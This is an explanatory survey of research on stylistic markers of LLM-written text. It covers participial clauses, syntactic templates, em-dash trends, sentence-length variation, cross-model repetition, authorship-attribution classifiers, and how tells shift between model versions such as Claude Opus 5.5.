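The first row includes closing "-ing" clauses that assert importance, a pattern many readers will recognise, as in "The library opened in 1987, highlighting the town's commitment to learning." It also includes harmless clauses, such as one from GPT-4o about a boxer "leaning on his agility". The ratio of 5.3 is for all these clauses combined, so the ratio for those that assert importance could be higher or lower.

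The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. All four post-trained models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, and the larger models were generally no closer to human writing than the smaller ones. Classifiers trained to separate human text from one model's text were typically 93–98% accurate, but a simpler type of classifier was only about 75% accurate on the base models. This is strong evidence that post-training creates much of the style, at least in Llama 3. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot run the same test on it.

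The classifiers did much worse on a different kind of text, scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Those trained on text from the post-trained models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from base models did not.

Later studies have found similar differences in other models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reviews studies that compared human and LLM texts on linguistic features like Biber's, and all of them found systematic differences. One study in *LLM style*, Reinhart's annotated list of research, compared many GPT, Gemini and Claude versions and also found a shift towards dense, informational prose, though the size of the shift varied a lot by model. Another study on the list greatly reduced the differences by training models further on real tweets.

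### Syntactic templates

Texts can repeat a grammatical pattern even when their words differ. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for this repetition using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur across texts. Software labels every word in a collection with one of 36 tags, such as JJ for an adjective. It then counts every run of tags of a chosen length, from four to eight, and keeps the 100 most frequent as the collection's templates.

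Take two invented sentences: "The guide offers a clear and practical introduction to tax law" and "This recipe makes a rich and creamy soup". Six words in each have the same tags:

| Tag | Part of speech | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBZ | Verb, present, third person singular | offers | makes |
| DT | Determiner | a | a |
| JJ | Adjective | clear | rich |
| CC | Coordinating conjunction | and | and |
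| JJ | Adjective | practical | creamy |
| NN | Singular noun | introduction | soup |

A search for repeated phrases would miss the match, because only "a" and "and" are the same. Yet this sequence appeared 103 times in 500 film summaries from OLMo-7B, a small open model. It also contains phrasal coordination, one of the constructions that GPT-4o overuses.

Shaib and colleagues had nine models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical studies. For film reviews, 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one template of six part-of-speech tags, compared with 38% of human texts. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made little difference. OLMo's figure stayed between 96% and 98% at every temperature tested.

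A longer text has more room for a template, however, and allowing for length changes the picture. The figures for GPT-4o and the human reference summaries are:

| Summaries of | With a template: human | With a template: GPT-4o | Templates per 100 words: human | Templates per 100 words: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 98% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| News articles | 36% | 91% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
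| Medical studies | 83% | 96% | 4.9 | 1.1 |

For news, all nine models still used clearly more templates per word than the human writers, but for reviews of medical studies, seven of the nine used fewer, probably because such reviews are formulaic no matter who writes them. The comparison of 95% with 38% therefore overstates how repetitive the models are.

A collection of human texts also tends to mix many writers, while each model's collection has only one. People differ a great deal in their grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 *New York Times* writers differed more from one another than from the LLMs. A fairer test of repetition would therefore compare a model with one prolific author.

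OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could also look for the source of the model's templates. About 75% of the templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of the pre-training data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. This is compatible with what Reinhart and colleagues found in Llama 3, since a model can learn a construction from human text and post-training can then make the model use it more often.

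*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) offers a partial update, using a formal grammar of English instead of template counts. It compares two generations of LLMs with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The newspaper's prose hardly changed between those years, but the newer models had less varied syntax than the older ones and much less varied vocabulary. The older models were base models, so the loss of variety could come from post-training rather than from another difference between the generations.

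### Formulas and lists

Opening formulas are remarks to the user, such as "Certainly! Here is a short history of the bridge." In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the smaller post-trained Llama 3 used the word "continuation" at 52 times the human rate, partly because some of its answers began with a phrase introducing the continuation of the text. An opening formula can be close to conclusive evidence about a single text, while most other tells are weak evidence. A person writing an encyclopedia article has no reason to begin it with "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and Wikipedia's editors can have an article with such a phrase deleted quickly. However, a user can easily remove the formula before publishing the text.

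A closing formula is a final sentence that sums up a text in grand terms, such as "Ultimately, the bridge stands as a reminder of what communities can achieve together." GPT-4o overuses words like "tapestry" and "vibrant", so Reinhart and colleagues suspect that it also tends to write such sentences, but they did not count them. Stock phrases in the middle of a text are easier to count. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its LLM texts and 870 times in its large collection of human texts. It also complains that models endlessly reuse favourite transitions, but describes this observation as anecdotal.

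Lists have a formula too. Each item gets a bold label, and the sentence after it often repeats the label:

- **Lower costs:** The scheme reduces costs for families.

Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research showing that the people and models that score answers in preference training tend to give higher scores to answers with lists and bold text. This could encourage language models to use such formatting, but it doesn't show how often they do. The formatting is hard to count because many collections contain only running prose. Useful comparisons would also need to use the same type of document, since a list with bold labels is normal in a manual but odd in a personal letter.

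### Em dashes and other punctuation

An em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. PubMed, the source of much evidence on words, is nearly useless for studying em dashes because it replaces most typographic punctuation with simpler characters. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, instead used medRxiv, a server for health-science preprints whose files keep the original dashes. Czuma took the first versions of 69,632 preprints from 2020 to 2025 and checked whether each Discussion section contained at least one em dash. The analysis plan was registered before the results were computed.

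The share was 4.2% before ChatGPT's release and 11.6% afterwards. Nearly all of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 4.4%. It reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The number of dashes rose 3.3-fold after an adjustment for length, so longer Discussions don't explain the increase.

Czuma ran two tests that could have undermined the result. In the first, a false dividing line in the middle of 2021 produced a change of only 0.13 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the second, Czuma measured the share in Acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish with an LLM, and found that it rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. The rise is tiny in percentage points, and Czuma treats it as essentially no effect, but the share still roughly doubled, compared with a 2.7-fold rise in the Discussions. This makes the second test less reassuring, since something other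 than LLMs, such as a change in word processors, could be behind a small part of the increase.

Czuma attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to slow adoption and to improvements in the models. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain all of it, because words such as "crucial" were already spreading through abstracts in 2023, while the frequency of dashes on medRxiv barely changed. Perhaps the models that authors used in 2023 produced fewer dashes than later ones.

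A share of 20% with em dashes does not mean that LLMs wrote 20% of the preprints, as Czuma stresses. Some people like dashes, and most LLM-assisted preprints may have none. Among the 2025 preprints that declared LLM help, 32.1% had a dash in the Discussion, against 19.9% of the rest. Using 32.1% as the rate for LLM-assisted papers in the mixture formula gives a rough share:

(20.3 − 4.2) / (32.1 − 4.2) ≈ 58%

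This figure is close to the 53% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical abstracts in 2025, but the match may be partly coincidental. Only about 80% of the declarations that Czuma's software found were real, and authors who declare LLM use may not be typical.

Dashes have also become more common outside science. *AI-Generated Substacks?* (Brewster, 2026) counted them in 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack, and found that the rate rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026. On the web pages that Pew Research Center sampled, the rate rose from 0.42 per 1,000 words in mid-2023 to 1.12 at the start of 2026.

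But published text can lag behind the models. For *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026), The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from AI-generated summaries, without searching the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words, and journalists also compared the LLM texts with other news outlets and with novels from 1950 to 2022. Only Claude still used more em dashes than the human writers. ChatGPT and Claude used denials with corrections, groups of three and "not only but also", counted together, more than the human writers or the other two models did. All four models used many nominalisations, as GPT-4o had two years earlier.

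The Economist suggests that a general lack of punctuation is a better sign of model-written text than the dash. The models used fewer commas and semicolons than the magazine's writers and hardly any parentheses, and their most overused word was "and". The test itself may partly explain this. The magazine notes that the models used less punctuation in part because they did not quote experts. They had only a summary and no web access, so they had no interviews to quote from. They might have used more commas if they had been given a reporter's notes.

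## Uniform length, register and wording

LLM text can also stand out by varying too little. Sentences in one text may be about the same length. A model may use a similar register for a chat, a short story and a research paper. It may also repeat the same phrases and ideas when it answers the same prompt many times. Researchers need to measure these separately, because a model can be uniform in one respect and varied in another. For instance, LLMs often use a wider range of words within a single text than people do.

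### Sentence length

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation of the sentence lengths divided by their mean. Four sentences of 19, 21, 20 and 20 words have a mean of 20 and differ from it by −1, 1, 0 and 0. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.71, so the spread is 0.71 / 20, or about 0.04. Sentences of 5, 38, 12 and 25 words have the same mean, but their standard deviation is 12.6 and their spread is about 0.63.

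Detection researchers often call this measure "burstiness", and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) calculates it this way. But the term is ambiguous. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) defines burstiness in one place by sentence length and in another by how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence.

Their measurements use sentence length. They took 500 research abstracts and had two small open models either rephrase each abstract or write a new one from its title. One model, LLaMA 7B, writes from left to right, like most LLMs. The other, LLaDA, is a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes.

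| Abstracts | Average spread | Chance that a human abstract varies more |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.334 | – |
| LLaMA, rephrased | 0.244 | 71% |
| LLaMA, from the title | 0.307 | 56% |
| LLaDA, rephrased | 0.251 | 71% |
| LLaDA, from the title | 0.184 | 87% |

The last column is a rough estimate, from the reported means and standard deviations, of the AUROC of a detector that uses only spread. It assumes bell-shaped distributions. For LLaMA's abstracts from titles, such a detector would do little better than guessing. Tarım and Onan describe LLaDA's burstiness as close to human, but by their own numbers its abstracts from titles are the furthest from human ones. Both models ran at temperature 0 and could write at most 128 tokens, or perhaps five sentences, so these results are a poor guide to how a current model writes an essay.

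Newer models seem to avoid short sentences, at least in news. In the comparison by Gude and colleagues, 32% of sentences in *New York Times* opening paragraphs from 2025 had 15 tokens (roughly words) or fewer. The figure was 1% for GPT-4o and at most 4% for the other post-trained models, but 35–39% for the older base models. The prompt may explain part of this gap. The post-trained models had to write a paragraph of about two or three sentences, which encourages putting more into each sentence, while the base models continued the text. GPT-4o also produced very few quotations, which are often short.

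*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) found that line lengths varied less in LLM poems than in human ones, though some human poems were just as regular.

People's writing also varies more from one text to the next than LLM writing does. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared 412 series of texts that people wrote over time with 1,236 LLM series, and measured how much 20 features of style, emotion and personality varied within each series. A classifier that used only these measures of variation was right 94% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "LLM". Variation in average sentence length was the most useful measure. Showing the models the earlier texts in a series did not remove the difference.

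### Word variety within a text

The type-token ratio, a simple measure of word variety, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.73 for human peer reviews and between 0.57 and 0.70 for reviews from 12 LLMs. Some of this gap is expected, because longer texts tend to have lower ratios, and the LLM reviews averaged 194 to 516 words while the human ones averaged 155. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest LLM reviews and still had the lowest ratio.

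Studies that control for text length tend to find instead that LLMs use a more varied vocabulary than humans. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) measured variety with a moving average, calculated over a window that slides through the text. The score was 42.99 for 120 LLM texts and 38.49 for 240 human texts. The human writers also repeated words close together much more often.

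This fits a habit that English teachers used to encourage, of swapping in a synonym to avoid repeating a word. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that LLM texts use a wider range of synonyms for the same meaning and have more varied wording within each document. Yet the variety is of a predictable sort. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), LLM texts had longer, rarer and more varied words than the human texts they were paired with, but each word was on average 6.5% less surprising in its context. (Perplexity, which many detectors use, rests on the same idea of surprise.)

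Huang and colleagues ranked the words in nine collections of texts by frequency and measured how steeply frequency falls beyond the 2,000 most common words. It fell more steeply in the LLM version of every collection, so LLMs drew on a narrower stock of rare words. For one set of forum answers, the slope rose from 1.65 in the human originals to 1.85 in Llama 3's rewrites. A reader couldn't notice this from a single text, which would still contain plenty of different words.

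### One register for many occasions

People adjust their wording to the reader and the kind of text, but GPT-4o seems to use some of the same words across genres. Reinhart and colleagues had it continue texts ranging from academic papers to television scripts, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations and "amidst" in 27%. Both words might suit a novel but sound wrong in a podcast transcript.

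In a broader test, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) scored continuations from 16 models on six dimensions of register. One dimension runs from involved writing, with many personal pronouns and expressions of opinion, to informational writing, with many nouns and long words. Human authors also shift in register between the first and second parts of a text, so the study compared each model's shift with theirs.

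Most models moved towards the informational end and towards explicit reference, which means spelling out what a speaker would leave to the situation. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best, shifting about as little as human writers do between two parts of the same text. In one example, a human memoirist reflects on the word "hope" in plain, slightly rambling sentences. The Llama base model continues in the same style, but GPT-4.5 calls hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

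The system prompt had a large effect on register, but temperature had no systematic effect. With ChatGPT's system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing was closer to that of the GPT-4 models than to its own writing when it was told only to continue the text. Results were also worse in Czech, where the best was about as far from human writing as the worst results in English.

A long human passage gives a model a style to copy, but most users don't supply one. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* therefore gave seven post-trained open models only a description of the situation, such as an online forum for short stories, and compared their texts with human ones in five registers. No model matched human writing in any register. Conversation was especially difficult, and all seven models wrote conversation that was less involved than that of real speakers. Adding up to three human examples to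 the prompt usually helped only a little.

The same study measured how much the texts within each register differed from one another. The models' texts generally varied less than human texts in academic writing, instructions, stories and news, although two models fell within the human range for academic writing. In conversation, the models' texts varied more than human ones and were also too informational on average.

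*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT could adapt its register to a limited extent, but only with careful prompting.

When language models edit human writing, they shift it toward the same register. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human essays, cutting pronouns by 40–60% and increasing the number of adjectives by 57–90%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. When people revised essays, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

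Rewriting by language models also makes different authors' writing more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of human texts. According to Nature Asia's summary of the final version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, and software that guesses personal characteristics from a person's writing was on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts.

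### Measuring repetition across texts

One measure of repetition in a collection of text is the number of different n-grams, or runs of n words, divided by the total number. "To be or not to be" contains five 2-grams, but "to be" occurs twice, so only four are different and the ratio is 0.8. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* uses this ratio to compare a memoir written by ChatGPT with a similar length of Henry Adams's autobiography. A human editor prompted ChatGPT and assembled the memoir. The paper also compares two mixed collections of about eight million words each.

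| Text | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 15% | 66% | 93% | 99% |
| ChatGPT memoir | 7% | 36% | 61% | 76% |
| Mixed human texts | 1.5% | 26% | 66% | 89% |
| Mixed LLM texts | 0.6% | 16% | 47% | 69% |

About a quarter of the four-word runs in the ChatGPT memoir repeat earlier ones, whereas Adams almost never repeats one. The memoir uses "as an AI" 110 times, while Adams's most frequent three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. The comparison is harsh because Adams was an unusually good stylist and the memoir dates from 2022. The larger collections are more informative, but their human and LLM texts don't match in topic. If many of the LLM texts answer the same few prompts, some of the repetition comes from the prompts.

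Compression ratio measures repetition of any length in a single number, the original size of a text divided by its compressed size. A program such as gzip replaces a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. A 1,000-kilobyte collection of stories that shrinks to 250 kilobytes has a ratio of 4 and is more repetitive than one that shrinks to 400, which has a ratio of 2.5. The collections should be the same size, because a larger one contains more earlier text to point back to.

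Neither measure notices when two texts express the same idea in different words. For that, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, a and b, as if they were arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Real embeddings contain far more than two numbers, but the calculation is the same.

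### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

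Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

But is 0.8 high? Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look dramatic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whoever wrote them. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.)

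As a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. High similarity was therefore two to three times as common in the original study as among pairs with different ideas, which is a real effect but far smaller than the first comparison suggests.

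The two groups also disagree about the study's most famous example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. In a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% used a river. So the answers did concentrate on one idea, but the description of two clusters was wrong. Time was, however, among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

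The two studies show that models repeat themselves, but not whether they do so more than people would. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a thousand people given the same request might often make the same comparison. Schaeffer's group ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but dropped it because they suspected that LLMs had written most of the submissions.

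### Datasets written by a model

Repetition that hardly matters to one user can spoil a dataset. If the newer models' rate holds, a team that asks for 1,000 metaphors about time would get roughly 800 that use a river. A collection of 1,000 generated stories could have far fewer than 1,000 plots. Splitting such a collection at random into training and test sets would put near-copies in both, which would make the test score too high.

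A worse problem arises when the label depends on who wrote the text. Suppose a company wants to detect fraudulent emails. It has 5,000 honest ones from real customers but hardly any fraudulent ones, so it uses an LLM to write 5,000. A classifier trained on these emails can get nearly everything right by learning to tell the LLM's writing from people's, without learning anything about fraud. Testing it on more emails from the same two sources won't expose the mistake. In use, it may miss a fraudulent email that a person wrote and flag an honest customer who used ChatGPT to fix their grammar.

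The classifiers of Reinhart and colleagues could usually recognise an LLM from grammar and style alone, so the voice is easy enough to learn. Huang and colleagues show that wording can affect a decision even when the meaning stays fixed. They had Llama 3 rewrite documents and GPT-4 rewrite search queries, then ran search methods that match words. Human queries tended to bring up the human versions of documents, and LLM queries the LLM versions. These search methods follow fixed formulas, so this is only indirect evidence about what a trained classifier would learn. A direct test would train the fraud classifier on the mixed collection and then try it on frauds that people wrote.

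Having the same model write both the honest and the fraudulent emails removes the easiest shortcut, but most of the frauds might still share a plot, such as an urgent invoice. More imaginative prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Asking a model to imitate different authors may not be enough either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models wrote reviews in the styles of individual human reviewers, and each model's reviews still formed their own cluster.

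Uniform data can also be useful. *SCAR* (2024) examined the example answers used to train assistants and found that those from GPT-3.5 Turbo often shared a structure, with bullet points and similar transitions. When asked about sorting algorithms, the model reliably suggested standard ones such as merge sort, while human answers ranged as far as the notoriously slow Stooge sort. The study's method selects training answers partly for their consistent style. This makes sense for an assistant that should always answer in the same manner, but it would be a bad way to choose examples for the fraud classifier.

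## How tells differ between models and change between versions

LLMs often give similar answers to the same request, but each model also has its own tells, and a new version usually loses some and gains others. A list of tells made from one model's text may therefore work badly on text from another model or a later version of the same one.

### Nearly 13,000 tells

In September 2026, the marketing agency Graphite published *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), which compares how often these habits appear in 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT and 90,000 LLM articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Сизов (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* that the models worked from summaries of the human articles. Franzen (2026) adds in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that they all received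 the same prompt, which did not ask them to imitate people or avoid known tells.

Graphite looked for single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which are patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". It counted any of these as a tell if a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers did, adjusted for the amount of text, and if it passed a minimum frequency. It found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash, and 65% of them belonged to only one model family.

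Both figures depend heavily on the counting rule. One habit can produce several tells, since "this matters", "matters most" and "why _ matters" are separate entries in Graphite's list for one version of Claude. The cut-off also makes the families look more different than they are. If GPT used a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and Claude at 1.9 times, the phrase would count as a tell of GPT alone. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises readers to treat the study with some skepticism because Graphite is a marketing company. But Graphite has released the articles and the tells, so readers can test a different cut-off.

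The newest model that the study covered from each family had a different profile:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent habit | Corrective phrasing ("rather than", "not just") | "Less X, more Y" | Intensifiers ("absolutely", "highly") |
| Times the human rate | 12 | 82 | 13 |
| Another favourite | "not simply" | "single most" | "furthermore" |
| Em dashes | 88% below the human rate | Close to the human rate | Far below the human rate |
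| Mannered prose, times the human score | 1.2 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |

Claude's figure of 82 doesn't necessarily mean a stronger habit than Astra's 12, because "rather than" is already a common phrase. Сизов also reports that some single constructions within Astra's group were over 100 times as common as in human text. The rise of corrective phrasing in GPT models seems well supported, because Zamaraeva and colleagues independently found it when they had GPT models write academic papers.

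"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics from 0 to 100 for mannered prose. These scores are a model's judgments, so they are weaker evidence than a count. Opus 5 rated its own articles as far more mannered than the human ones, so it showed no obvious bias in its own favour.

Models also differ in grammar. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) examines constructions that take extra effort to read, using paraphrases for comparison. The leading models overused rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns (an invented example is "to gate a release"), inanimate subjects ("the results argue for caution") and some relative clauses without "that" ("the plan the board rejected"). The models differed notably, and the effects were smaller overall in essays than in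 conversations.

### Recognising a model by its style

Software could usually tell which of five 2024 models had written a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same set of prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves, choosing between only two models, were right 60–70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*.

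To find out what the classifier was using, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another LLM | 91.4% |
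| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroyed every sentence pattern but left accuracy close to 90%, so word choice alone identifies a model fairly well. Even very ordinary words differ in frequency, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the other four models. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude often referred back to the prompt with a phrase like "According to the text".

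The results for paraphrases and translations are more surprising because those texts have new wording. Sun and colleagues conclude that models also differ in what they write about. ChatGPT tended to explain things at length, while Claude kept to the main points. But the team trained a new classifier each time, so the results show only that reworded texts still differ. A classifier trained on the original answers might not recognise a paraphrase if someone reworded a text to hide its source.

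Models in the same family seem to share most of their style. A classifier choosing among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could barely tell apart texts that one model wrote at different temperatures. Families differ even before post-training, but post-training makes them easier to tell apart. For four small open models, accuracy was 96.3% with the post-trained versions and 87.3% with the base versions, although the two groups answered different kinds of prompts.

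A classifier like this can only choose among the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. It also attributed most answers from Claude and Gemini to ChatGPT when the team left those models out. In practice, a text could come from any of dozens of models, so even a confident attribution may be wrong because the classifier was not trained on the true source.

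Other models may resemble ChatGPT because their developers train on text it has written. Sun and colleagues showed that style can spread this way. When they trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These results make it plausible that Grok learned from ChatGPT, but they do not prove it.

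### From one version to the next

A classifier also needs updating when a model changes. Druck found about 3,700 tells in GPT-6 Astra, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models shared roughly 2,300 tells, 45% of all those found in either, so about six in ten of Sol's tells were still tells in Astra. But Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, and "in addition" one-fourteenth as often.

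Language models' use of em dashes has risen and then fallen. According to Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, GPT-3.5 did not use them, GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor, and GPT-4.1 used even more. This fits the pattern in medical preprints, where dash use changed little in 2023 and rose later. Astra uses 95% fewer em dashes than GPT-5 and is 88% below the human rate, which implies that GPT-5 uses them at between two and three times the human rate.

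ChatGPT's own use of "delve" also fell between June 2024 and July 2025, according to a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 300,000 of its messages, described by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Some of the decline of "delve" in published papers may therefore come from changes in the models, although that decline began before June 2024.

### Why famous tells can fade without making text more human

Graphite tracked 11 well-known tells, including formulaic endings and words associated with AI. Their average strength, or how well they distinguish a model's text from human text, fell by 21% to 50% in the three model families. Astra uses a group of well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers did, but its overall word choice differs more from theirs than GPT-4.1's did.

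Graphite measures this overall distance with a word-distribution divergence. For every word, it compares the share of the text that the word makes up in the model's articles with its share in the human articles. Word order makes no difference. The result is a single number, which would be 0 if every word had the same share in both. Statisticians have several formulas for this. A simple one adds up the differences and halves the total, as in this imaginary language of four words:

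| Word | Human | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| also | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| delve | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| rather | 14% | 13% | 23% |

The older model's distance is (2 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 2 = 4 percentage points, or 0.04. The newer model's distance is (6 + 3 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 9 points, or 0.09, even though it uses "delve" exactly as often as people do. Someone who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that the newer model writes more like people than the older one does.

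Astra also developed other habits as the eleven tells faded, and those tells are only a tiny part of its vocabulary. Franzen reports a divergence of 0.109 for Astra, up from 0.101 for Sol. Such numbers are most useful for comparing models within the same study, since even two collections of human articles would not score exactly 0.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and Graphite added it to the comparison nine days later. Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) reports that the model's divergence is 19% lower than Opus 5's, at 0.052 compared with 0.064. But the number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. The number had fallen more between earlier versions, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6.

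The two measures can give conflicting results because they weight words and phrases differently. A phrase used at twice the human rate adds as much to the count as one used at 100 times the human rate, and most possible phrases are rare. The divergence depends mainly on common words and does not measure phrases. Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers did, but the phrase is rare enough that it hardly affects the divergence.

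Some of Opus 5.5's tells look like replacements for older ones. Сизов notes that the model now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still often describes something as more than X. The frame "is more than a _ it" appears 98 times as often in its text as in human articles. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. The mannered-prose score fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5, which is closer to the human score of 6.65 but still above Astra's 7.91.

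The biggest change is in punctuation. Graphite counted 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5's articles and 0.015 in those of Opus 5.5, or about one in every 67,000 words. Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, found a similar drop in chat replies from August and September 2026, as reported in IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026):

| Chat replies | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
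| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per reply | 453 | 481 |

Opus 5 used about seven em dashes per reply on average, whereas Opus 5.5 uses about 0.4. Opus 5 also used them five times as often in chat as in Graphite's articles, so its dash use could seem excessive in chat and normal in the articles.

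If a text has many em dashes, that is now evidence that it isn't unedited output from Astra or Opus 5.5, though an older model could still have written it. People still suspect that text with em dashes was written by AI. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide.

### What developers have said

When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it said users had been concerned about how Opus 5 communicated, according to Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026). Early testers called the new model's prose clearer, but Anthropic published these testimonials itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) also claims clearer writing for that smaller model.

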